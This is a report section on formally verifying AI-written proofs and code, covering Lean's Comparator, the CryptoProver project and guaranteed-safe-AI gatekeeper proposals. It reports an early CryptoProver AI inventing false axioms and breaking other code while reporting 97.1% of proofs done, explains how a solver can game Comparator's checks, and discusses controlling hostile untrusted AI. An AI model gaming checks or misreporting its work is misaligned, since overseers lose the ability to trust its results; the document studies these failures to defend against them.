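A separate reviewer works without the first model's conversation, but it makes its own mistakes. In one test by Amster and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.6 compared Dafny contracts with requests in a single step. It rejected 20% of the faithful contracts and missed a quarter of the mismatches that the researchers had created by altering the request. Every faulty pair had already passed Dafny's own check.

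Using a model from another company might reduce shared mistakes. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts written by Claude, none of which were formal specifications. Two fresh reviews by Claude found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by Claude and one by a different model found 56.7%. But the mixed pair was not significantly better than two reviews by the strongest outside model, GPT-5.4, so the gain may have come from a better reviewer rather than a different one.

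Song also cites research on more than 350 models. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Larger and more accurate models shared more of their errors, so a second model's opinion may become less independent as models improve.

### The dispute over who can read specifications

In *Prediction* (December 2025), the computer scientist Martin Kleppmann argued that AI would make formal verification mainstream. He expected AI to write the proofs, leaving people with the challenge of defining the specification. He thought AI could help with that too, by translating between formal and ordinary language. Some subtleties might get lost in translation, but this seemed to him "a manageable risk".

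De Moura made a similar case two months later in *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?*, calling specification the core engineering work of the future. For people who find logical formulas difficult, he suggests using a slow but obviously correct program as the specification. For sorting, such a program could try every order of the list until it finds one that is increasing. The AI then writes a fast program and proves that the two always give the same result.

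Using a slow program as the specification is a good idea for anyone who can read code but not logic. But the program returns one particular answer, so it is too strong a specification when several answers would be acceptable, as with two customers called Jones. It also can't express a requirement about timing leaks.

Benjamin Congdon replied to Kleppmann that reviewing an AI's specification is useless unless the reviewer knows enough to find holes in it. Congdon quotes a joke by Hillel Wayne, who teaches TLA+, that all the world's TLA+ experts would probably fit in a large school bus. As a remedy, Congdon proposes that universities teach formal verification to undergraduates.

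Wayne answered both Kleppmann and de Moura in March 2026, in *LLMs are bad at vibing specifications*. His main example is a project whose AI-written specification lets the system import data if the policy allows unsigned data or if the data is signed. The specification checks that the system refuses unsigned data when the policy forbids it, and that it accepts signed data. Both properties follow directly from the import rule, so neither check could fail. The file also didn't compile, so evidently nobody had run it.

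According to Wayne, AI tends to write obvious properties like these, while the value of formal methods comes from subtle ones, such as those that catch a fault that appears only after several steps in an unlucky order. Experts got much better specifications from the same tools. Wayne considers this a problem because AI won't bring verification to ordinary programmers if they must already know formal methods to use it well. He added that his article might be out of date by June.

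Unfamiliar notation makes specifications harder to review, but reviewers can also misjudge those written in a language they know. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman and Murali (2026) gave 86 Python programmers short functions and AI-written postconditions, both in Python. The programmers recognized 74% of the correct postconditions but only 49% of the incorrect ones, about what they would get by guessing. They were equally confident in judging both kinds.

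One of the functions returns the common elements of two lists, sorted and without repeats. For [1, 1, 2] and [1, 4], the right result is [1]. The incorrect postcondition rebuilt the expected answer from the first list without removing repeats, so it required [1, 1]. All the postconditions the study counted as incorrect likewise rejected some right answer, so the 49% is about contracts that are too strong. The programmers also rated how completely each postcondition described the function, but their ratings correlated only weakly with the number of bugs it could catch.

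De Moura hopes that AI can explain specifications to people who can't read them. In this experiment, plain-language explanations did not improve the programmers' judgment overall, and inaccurate ones made them more confident than having no explanation did. The explanations came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Better models would make fewer mistakes, but a reader who depends on the explanation still can't tell when it is wrong.

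Much of Kleppmann's forecast has since come true. In 2025 he guessed that only a few hundred people knew how to write such proofs. In September 2026 Lance Fortnow wrote on the blog Computational Complexity that nobody needs to write Lean code any more, because AI can generate it, and that the formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem had "hardly caused a stir". The shortage of people who can write proofs therefore matters much less than it did.

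The shortage of people who can read specifications still matters. In *Asking the Right Question*, Miranda (2026) proposes that the verifier check the answer while a person checks the question, and notes that the person must then understand the statement, its definitions and its assumptions. This is easy for Fermat's Last Theorem but hard for the classification of finite simple groups, whose definitions few people have reviewed. Kleppmann's "manageable" is fair when an expert reads a short specification. The drafting scores and the experiment with programmers give little reason to apply it to long specifications that nobody on the project can read.

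Being able to read a specification doesn't settle who should approve it. De Moura notes that a specification for a voting system or a medical device contains value judgments. A formal text at least makes these judgments visible, so voters or patients can object to them.

### Fixing the specification first

Whoever drafts the specification, the simplest precaution is to finish it before the output exists, so that nobody can adjust it to fit an existing program or proof.

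The specification can also be built from definitions that many people have already used. In a Lean community (2025) discussion about how to judge announced proofs, Jason Rute asked for separate files that contain only the statement and import nothing outside Mathlib. A reader can then concentrate on a small file. Mathlib's definitions can still surprise people, as `HasSum` did, but mathematicians who use them elsewhere have a chance to find the faults.

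For software, the specification can be based on a public standard that neither the AI nor its user wrote. Someone still has to translate the standard into a formal specification, and the wrong constant for ML-KEM came from that step.

The AI should also be unable to edit the specification while it works. The instructions for lean-eval, a set of Lean problems, list the files solvers may edit and those they should leave alone, including the one with the statement. De Moura would also keep the verifier independent of the company that sells the AI, because a company that supplies both has a conflict of interest.

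In Lean, the meaning of a statement depends on definitions in other files, so protecting only the file with the statement is not enough. Suppose the task is to prove the Goldbach conjecture about sums of two primes. A solver could submit a theorem with exactly the right wording in a project where "prime" means "any positive number", and Lean would accept the proof.

### How Comparator works

Lean's *Comparator* is a tool that prevents this substitution. The person who sets the task writes a challenge file containing the statement, with the placeholder `sorry` where the proof should go. The solver supplies a solution file with the same statement and a real proof. A settings file lists the theorems to compare and the axioms that the proof may use. Comparator then does the following:

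1. It compiles the challenge in a *sandbox*, a restricted environment that limits which files the code can change.
2. It exports the compiled challenge to a data format that it can read without running the code.
3. It compiles and exports the solution in the same way.
4. It checks that the listed theorems have the same statements in both files, and that every definition those statements use is the same too.
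5. It checks that the proofs use only the permitted axioms.
6. It sends the solution through Lean's kernel, and through Nanoda as well if the user chooses.

The false definition of "prime" fails at step 4. An invented axiom that asserts the answer fails at step 5.

Users of Comparator have to trust the sandbox, the kernel, and everything that the challenge file imports. They must also avoid compiling the solution before running Comparator, because compiling a Lean file can run code, and a malicious solution could rewrite the challenge. Lean's reference manual calls Comparator the "gold standard" but recommends it only for high-risk cases, such as competitions with large prizes.

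Comparator can't judge whether the challenge says what its author meant. It also has a documented weakness when the solver has to supply a definition as well as a proof. Someone might want to know whether a conjecture is true without saying in advance which answer they expect. The documentation uses the Riemann hypothesis, a famous statement about prime numbers:

```
def ChallengeSolution : Prop := sorry
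theorem challenge : RiemannHypothesis ↔ ChallengeSolution := sorry
```

The solver should replace the first `sorry` with True or False, then prove that the hypothesis is equivalent to that answer. But the solver can write this instead:

```
def ChallengeSolution : Prop := RiemannHypothesis
```

The theorem now states that the Riemann hypothesis is true exactly when the Riemann hypothesis is true. Comparator accepts the one-step proof. It checks that the supplied definition has the right name and type, but "True", "False" and "RiemannHypothesis" all have the same type.

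The documentation therefore tells users to have every supplied definition checked separately, possibly by a person. For a yes-or-no question, the person setting the task could avoid the problem by writing one challenge for the statement and another for its negation, and accepting a proof of either. This doesn't work when the task is to find a formula. Someone who asks for a formula for the number of cells in version n could get back the rule for adding cells, which is correct but unhelpful.

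### What CryptoProver left for people

Sun, Fong and colleagues (2026), in *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries*, describe CryptoProver, a system that divides the specification between people and an AI. They used it on curve25519-dalek, a cryptographic library that the messaging app Signal relies on. An earlier verification had taken three people five months. With Claude Fable 5, CryptoProver built a new proof in 11.4 hours, at a recorded cost of $466.99.

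Before the 11.4 hours began, people had already written the contracts for the library's public functions and a trusted collection of definitions, arithmetic facts and 48 axioms. They had also divided the proof into parts and chosen the order. The AI wrote the internal specifications and all the proofs that connect the code to the public contracts, without changing the code. The 11.4 hours and the five months therefore don't measure the same job, though Sun and colleagues still expect a large saving in human effort.

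Letting the AI write the internal specifications was fairly safe because the public contracts were fixed. Suppose a public function needs a helper function to return a number below some limit. If the AI's contract for the helper leaves out the limit, the proof for the public function fails. If the contract includes a limit that the helper can exceed, the helper's proof fails. During the run, the AI wrote a false internal specification and corrected it after a machine-checked counterexample.

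This protection disappears if the AI can change the fixed parts or add to them. In an early version of the system, most of the rules were only instructions in the prompt. The AI reported finishing 97.1% of the proofs, but an audit found that 11 of them relied on axioms it had invented, ten of which were false for some inputs. One of these amounted to claiming that any string of bytes was the compressed form of any point on the curve. Another five proofs had broken other parts of the library. A program enforced only one rule, that the specification must stay the same, and the AI followed it in all 451 rounds of work.

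CryptoProver now enforces its rules with eight automatic checks. One compares the specification, byte for byte, with a copy that the AI can't reach, and another rejects new axioms. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that the checks cover only the kinds of cheating they thought of.

CryptoProver was also applied to a widely used implementation of ChaCha20, a cipher with a public standard. People wrote a formal version of the standard and validated it independently. Claude Opus 4.8 then produced the proofs in 15 minutes for $4.14.

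Neither result shows that the public contracts are the right ones, or that the code is safe from timing attacks. Sun and colleagues describe writing the requirements as the last major human task, and they expect AI to help with that too. People would then have to review the contracts instead of writing them.

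## Using checked outputs from an AI that is not trusted

In an early version of CryptoProver, the AI invented false axioms to finish its proofs. Once an automatic check blocked new axioms, people could use the finished proofs without knowing whether the AI would still cheat if it could.

Some researchers hope that people can use outputs from even a hostile AI, without trusting its aims, if the outputs pass a sound check against a faithful specification. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) apply this idea in *Provably safe systems* to AI far more capable than people. They argue that no AI can prove a false theorem, so people can check its proofs "independent of the alignment status" of the AI, meaning whether or not its aims match people's aims. In their proposal, the AI may write the program and the proof but not the checker, and people keep control of the specification.

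The reasoning is correct, since the bound on undetected errors doesn't depend on the producer. But it only helps under three conditions:

1. Someone other than the AI wrote the specification, or reviewed it carefully enough to find a deliberate flaw.
2. The specification rules out the harms that matter, as well as describing the function people want.
3. People use the output only for what the specification covers.

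The second condition is much harder to meet when the producer may be hostile. Suppose a company asks for a payroll program and its specification says how much to pay each employee. A program could pay everyone correctly and also send their bank details to a stranger. Few companies would think of forbidding this when they hire a reputable programmer. A specification for an untrusted AI has to include requirements that nobody would bother to tell a trustworthy person, and any choices it leaves open must be harmless.

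The third condition would rule out relying on the lean-zip theorem when opening files from strangers.

Checking also can't make an AI cooperate. A hostile AI could simply fail to deliver anything that passes, so people shouldn't depend on one for urgent work.

### Which tasks suit an untrusted AI

Here are five kinds of task, starting with the one that best meets the conditions:

| Task | Where the specification comes from | What can go wrong |
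|---|---|---|
| Prove a theorem stated in well-reviewed definitions | A statement that experts can read | People overstate what the theorem says |
| Write code that matches a public standard | A published document | Errors in formalizing the standard, and harms it doesn't mention |
| Rewrite an existing program | The old program | The new program copies old faults |
| Build a business system | An agreement among its users | The users want different things |
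| Act in the physical world and "do no harm" | A definition of harm and a model of the world | Both leave things out |

A proof is fairly safe to accept because it doesn't do anything by itself, though people still need to compile it in a sandbox.

When a specification comes from a public standard, the AI had no part in deciding what the code should do, and many experts may have reviewed the document. But standards mostly describe correct results, so someone has to add requirements that rule out harms such as timing leaks.

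When people replace a program, they can answer almost any question about what the new one should do by running the old one. If they want exactly the same behaviour, the old program may be an even better specification than a standard. But they usually also want to remove faults. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of translating a program from C to Rust, and proposes requiring the new program to be equivalent to the old one and free of certain kinds of security flaw. These requirements can conflict. If the old program overwrites its own memory when someone enters a very long password, an exactly equivalent program has the same flaw.

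Someone therefore has to decide which behaviour to keep. For replacing old software on a large scale, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that AI infer what the old code was meant to do and work out the specification with the people concerned. An AI that infers a program's purpose is drafting its specification, so if the AI is untrusted, those people would need to review every change from the old behaviour.

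A business system can be hard to specify even if everyone understands formal notation. Suppose a warehouse has 100 doses of a drug and two hospitals each ask for 80. The system could send 50 to each, send 80 to the hospital that asked first, or divide the doses in proportion to each hospital's number of patients. An AI could prove that a program follows any one of these rules, but the hospitals would still disagree about which is fair.

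A household robot is even harder to check. Dalrymple and colleagues want it to clean, fetch things and move around people while "ensuring no harm comes to humans". To check this, someone has to define harm and predict the effects of the robot's actions in homes with different layouts and people.

### Guaranteed safe AI

*Guaranteed safe AI* is a family of proposals for meeting these conditions even in difficult cases. Dalrymple and colleagues define it by three parts:

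| Part | What it must supply | A weak version | A strong version |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | Predictions of what each output would cause, including how uncertain they are | A trained simulator that nobody can inspect | Models of cause and effect that experts have fully audited |
| Safety specification | A precise description of which effects are acceptable | Rules in English that an AI interprets | Formal rules, written by people, that cover safety comprehensively |
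| Verifier | A guarantee that the AI meets the specification according to the world model | Improvised tests | A proven upper limit on the chance of failure |

In the terms used earlier, the world model formalizes K, the facts about the world, and the safety specification formalizes R, what people want to be true once the output is in use. Unlike an ordinary contract, which limits a program's results, a safety specification limits what happens because of those results.

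The simplest arrangement uses a *gatekeeper*, a program or device between the AI and the world. The AI proposes an action with a proof that the action's effects will be acceptable according to the world model. The gatekeeper checks the proof and blocks the action if the check fails. Tegmark and Omohundro propose building gatekeepers into hardware, so that a drone or an AI chip would not operate without a valid proof.

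A gatekeeper doesn't require proofs about the AI's own neural network. This answers one of Zac Hatfield-Dodds's objections in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, that networks with billions of parameters are far too large to verify. But Tegmark and Omohundro also want to replace most deployed networks with ordinary, verified code that does the same job. Hatfield-Dodds doubts that such code would match machine learning at what machine learning does best, and Tegmark and Omohundro offer little evidence that it would.

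Tegmark and Omohundro argue that formal proof is the only way to control very powerful AI. A computer has a finite number of states, so if it can never reach an unsafe one, someone could in principle prove this by listing every state it can reach and checking each one. If no proof exists, there must be some way to make the computer reach an unsafe state, and a powerful AI might find it.

This is true of a formal model of the computer, but a system may still be safe even if nobody has found a proof. Just 64 bits of memory have 2⁶⁴ possible states, or about 18 billion billion, and the shortest proof for a real system might be too long for anyone to find. The argument also assumes people have correctly defined "unsafe".

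### Defining harm

Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that harm is hard to define. For example, whether a chatbot's advice causes harm can depend on almost anything about the person who receives it. A specification could forbid only advice that the chatbot believes is harmful, but the verifier would then need a reliable way to read the chatbot's beliefs. People also disagree about what counts as harm.

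One way around this is to use a *proxy*, something easier to measure that usually goes along with harm. For a household robot, the proxy might be the number of injuries people report. But a robot that searched hard for ways to keep that number low might prevent people from reporting injuries.

Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* mainly argues that a system needs a definition of safety only for its own setting. For an electrical grid, engineers can specify safe ranges for voltage and temperature without defining harm in general. Ammann agrees that the approach is unsuitable for chatbots because natural language is too open-ended.

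Another option is to limit how much an AI adds to the risk that people already face. In *Safeguarded AI*, the 2026 plan for a British research programme, Ammann suggests comparing the chance of harm with what it would be if the system did nothing. If someone has a 2% chance of falling with a robot switched off and a 2.1% chance with it on, the robot adds 0.1 percentage points to the risk. People would still have to decide what "doing nothing" means for a robot that is already carrying a pan of hot oil.

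### The DNA synthesizer

The two sides have argued most concretely about machines that make DNA to order. Tegmark and Omohundro wrote that these machines should not operate without a proof of safety, so that terrorists could not use AI to make a deadly virus.

Dickson replied in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that predicting precisely how a new virus affects people would require simulating a whole human body, perhaps for years of simulated time. In 2022, a leading project simulated 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, whereas a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Hatfield-Dodds likewise said that the proposal would require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

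The proponents answered with narrower specifications:

| The machine may make | What the check requires | What the specification gets wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Only DNA that can't harm people | A model of the human body | Nobody can build the model |
| Only DNA whose proteins can't help a virus enter human cells | A model of how pairs of proteins interact | Allows DNA that causes harm in other ways, and blocks some gene therapies |
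| Only DNA on an approved list | A comparison with the list | Repeats any mistake in the list, and blocks useful new DNA |

The second version is Ammann's. It avoids simulating a body, although Ammann says that building a full defence on it is beyond current technology. Dickson notes that DNA could also cause harm if someone inserted it directly into human cells, and a test for viral entry wouldn't cover that.

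Omohundro gives the third version in a comment on Ammann's reply. A biosafety board would choose the approved sequences, and the gatekeeper would only have to stop an AI from making anything else. This is much more realistic, and it would be valuable if AI systems try to get around the controls on such machines. But the experts on the board, not the proof, would determine which DNA is safe. Omohundro says the proposal never involved judging the safety of DNA automatically, though the 2023 paper did call for designs that were "provably safe for humans".

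### Models that leave things out

Researchers had identified the difficulty of modelling the world long before these proposals. *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2016) considers a self-driving car in rush-hour traffic. It may be impossible even to list everything that could affect the car. It is also unclear how to specify the part that recognizes pedestrians, since nobody has a formal definition of what a pedestrian looks like.

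For the recognition problem, they suggest specifying the whole car instead of each part. The car must keep a minimum distance from every object, whatever the object is. *VERIFAI* (2019), a toolkit for analysing AI-based systems, takes the same approach. This makes the specification much easier to write, but the car still measures distances with its sensors. If the sensors miss a pedestrian, the car may satisfy the rule according to its own measurements and still hit them.

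Ammann answers the modelling problem by arguing that a model can be useful without being exact. It can allow for every behaviour that might really happen, along with some that won't. A proof that covers all of these behaviours also covers the real one. Formal methods researchers call such a model a sound *overapproximation*.

Suppose a car is travelling at 20 metres per second and, in the model, its brakes slow it by at least 5 metres per second every second. It will then stop within 20² / (2 × 5) = 40 metres. If the brakes actually slow it by 8 metres per second every second, it stops in 25 metres, which the proof also covers. On ice, they might slow it by only 1 metre per second every second, and the car would need 200 metres. The model could include ice, but the car would then have to stay 200 metres from everything in front of it, even on a dry road.

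Seshia and colleagues warned that, in traffic, a model that allows for everything produces so many false alarms that it becomes useless. They propose that the car instead monitor whether its assumptions hold while driving. For example, it could measure tyre grip and slow down when the grip gets worse. A monitor can detect only problems that someone thought of, and it has to detect them early enough for the car to respond.

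Ammann describes a design that also limits what anyone has to prove about the AI. An untrusted AI drives the car, but a simple backup controller takes over before the car reaches a point where the backup could no longer stop it safely. Suppose the car is travelling at 20 metres per second, the backup needs 40 metres to stop it, and a stationary truck is 62 metres ahead. The system checks once a second. At the next check the gap will be 42 metres, which is enough to stop, so the AI can drive until then. The backup must then brake, because a second later the gap would be only 22 metres.

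The backup design suits an untrusted AI well because people need to understand only the brakes and the gap, not the AI's plans. But it requires a safe state to return to. Dalrymple and colleagues also imagine an AI that stabilizes the climate by large-scale engineering, and switching to a backup might not undo a mistake in that work.

Small errors in a model also add up over time. According to Dalrymple and colleagues, if the chance that the model is wrong is at most ε at each step, a system with a proof of safety will stay safe for n steps with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε = 0.1%, this bound is about 90% for 100 steps but only 37% for 1,000. Dickson predicts that any guarantees about the physical world will be approximate and cover only short periods. Ammann replies that short guarantees are still useful if the system must pass a new check before continuing.

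Dickson also uses Mars missions to show how little of the total risk a software proof may cover. Engineers verified software for the lander that took the Perseverance rover to Mars, but they proved nothing about the landing. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes about a fifth of the risk to software. If perfect software removed that fifth and nothing else changed, the failure rate would fall from 50% to 40%, which would be a worthwhile improvement but far from a guarantee of a safe landing.

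Hatfield-Dodds concludes that guaranteed safe AI has "just moved" the problem, because someone must now show that the world model matches reality. Its proponents reply that every approach to AI safety makes assumptions about the world, and that they at least write theirs down so that others can question them. This is an advantage, but only if someone can review the whole model. A world model for a city could be much longer than the specifications that reviewers already struggle with.

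Even a real guarantee depends on assumptions, and a monitor checks whether they still hold. It is therefore unfair of Hatfield-Dodds to add, in a comment on Ammann's reply, that monitoring would be pointless if there really were a guarantee. Hatfield-Dodds complains more convincingly in the same comment that advocates point to simple, well-understood settings to argue that the approach is feasible, but to very powerful AI to argue that it is necessary. A verified controller for an electrical grid would make the grid safer but would not control an AI that acts elsewhere.

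Dickson also asks how anyone can know that the machine in front of them is the one the proof describes. It might have a faulty part or a hidden backdoor. Ammann suggests cryptographic labels and hardware that resists tampering, but people would then have to trust that hardware. Ammann's 2026 plan still lists this as an open problem.

### The Safeguarded AI programme in 2026

The largest test of these ideas in this report is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). It began in 2024 under David Dalrymple, lead author on the guaranteed safe AI paper, and will end in late 2027. It originally aimed to show that AI could do valuable work in the physical world under mathematical guarantees. Dalrymple hoped this would persuade governments and companies to deploy powerful AI only through gatekeepers.

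In April 2025 the programme had nine teams working on applications. One planned to provide guarantees for AI that manages business processes, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025). Another studied supply chains for medicines. Its members interviewed more than 80 people in the industry before choosing what to build, according to ARIA's programme page, *Safeguarded AI*.

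The programme has since moved the £18 million meant for training a specialized AI into tools for writing and checking formal models. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that general AI systems were improving faster than expected, so there was little point in paying a team to train a specialized one. The programme later cancelled a planned second round of funding for applications in the physical world and made cybersecurity its main focus. Nora Ammann has taken over as director, and Dalrymple is now an adviser.

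Ammann says another reason for the change is that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. ARIA adds that the programme had assumed dangerous AI might not become openly available, and that this assumption had proved false. A gatekeeper offers little protection if people can get an equally capable AI without one.

The programme now has eight cybersecurity projects sharing £22 million. They include work on containing AI agents and on the code on millions of Android phones. For software, people can often write an exact specification and test the result against real attacks. The change of focus therefore makes success more likely but leaves Dickson's doubts about the physical world largely untested.

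Dickson had also predicted that AI would help with proofs long before it helped much with models and specifications. AI clearly does help with proofs now, as CryptoProver's 11.4-hour proof shows. The second part of the prediction looks too pessimistic for software, because AI can now draft many short contracts correctly. However, progress on contracts is little evidence that AI can help model human bodies or busy cities.

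Ammann writes that as proofs become easier, "the trust base concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions". The programme is therefore developing ways for people to explain what they want and to audit specifications, for example by having AI point out hidden assumptions and surprising cases. It also addresses disagreement between users. ARIA has funded six teams to study how specifications can reflect social values and how society should govern their use. Ammann's plan includes methods for groups to discuss acceptable risks and bargain over them, which the two hospitals would need.

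These are still research aims, and Ammann says the benefit of AI in this work depends partly on how aligned and reliable the AI is. The kernel will reject a bad proof from an untrusted AI, but if people ask the same AI to look for gaps in a specification, it could report the harmless ones and omit one it plans to exploit.
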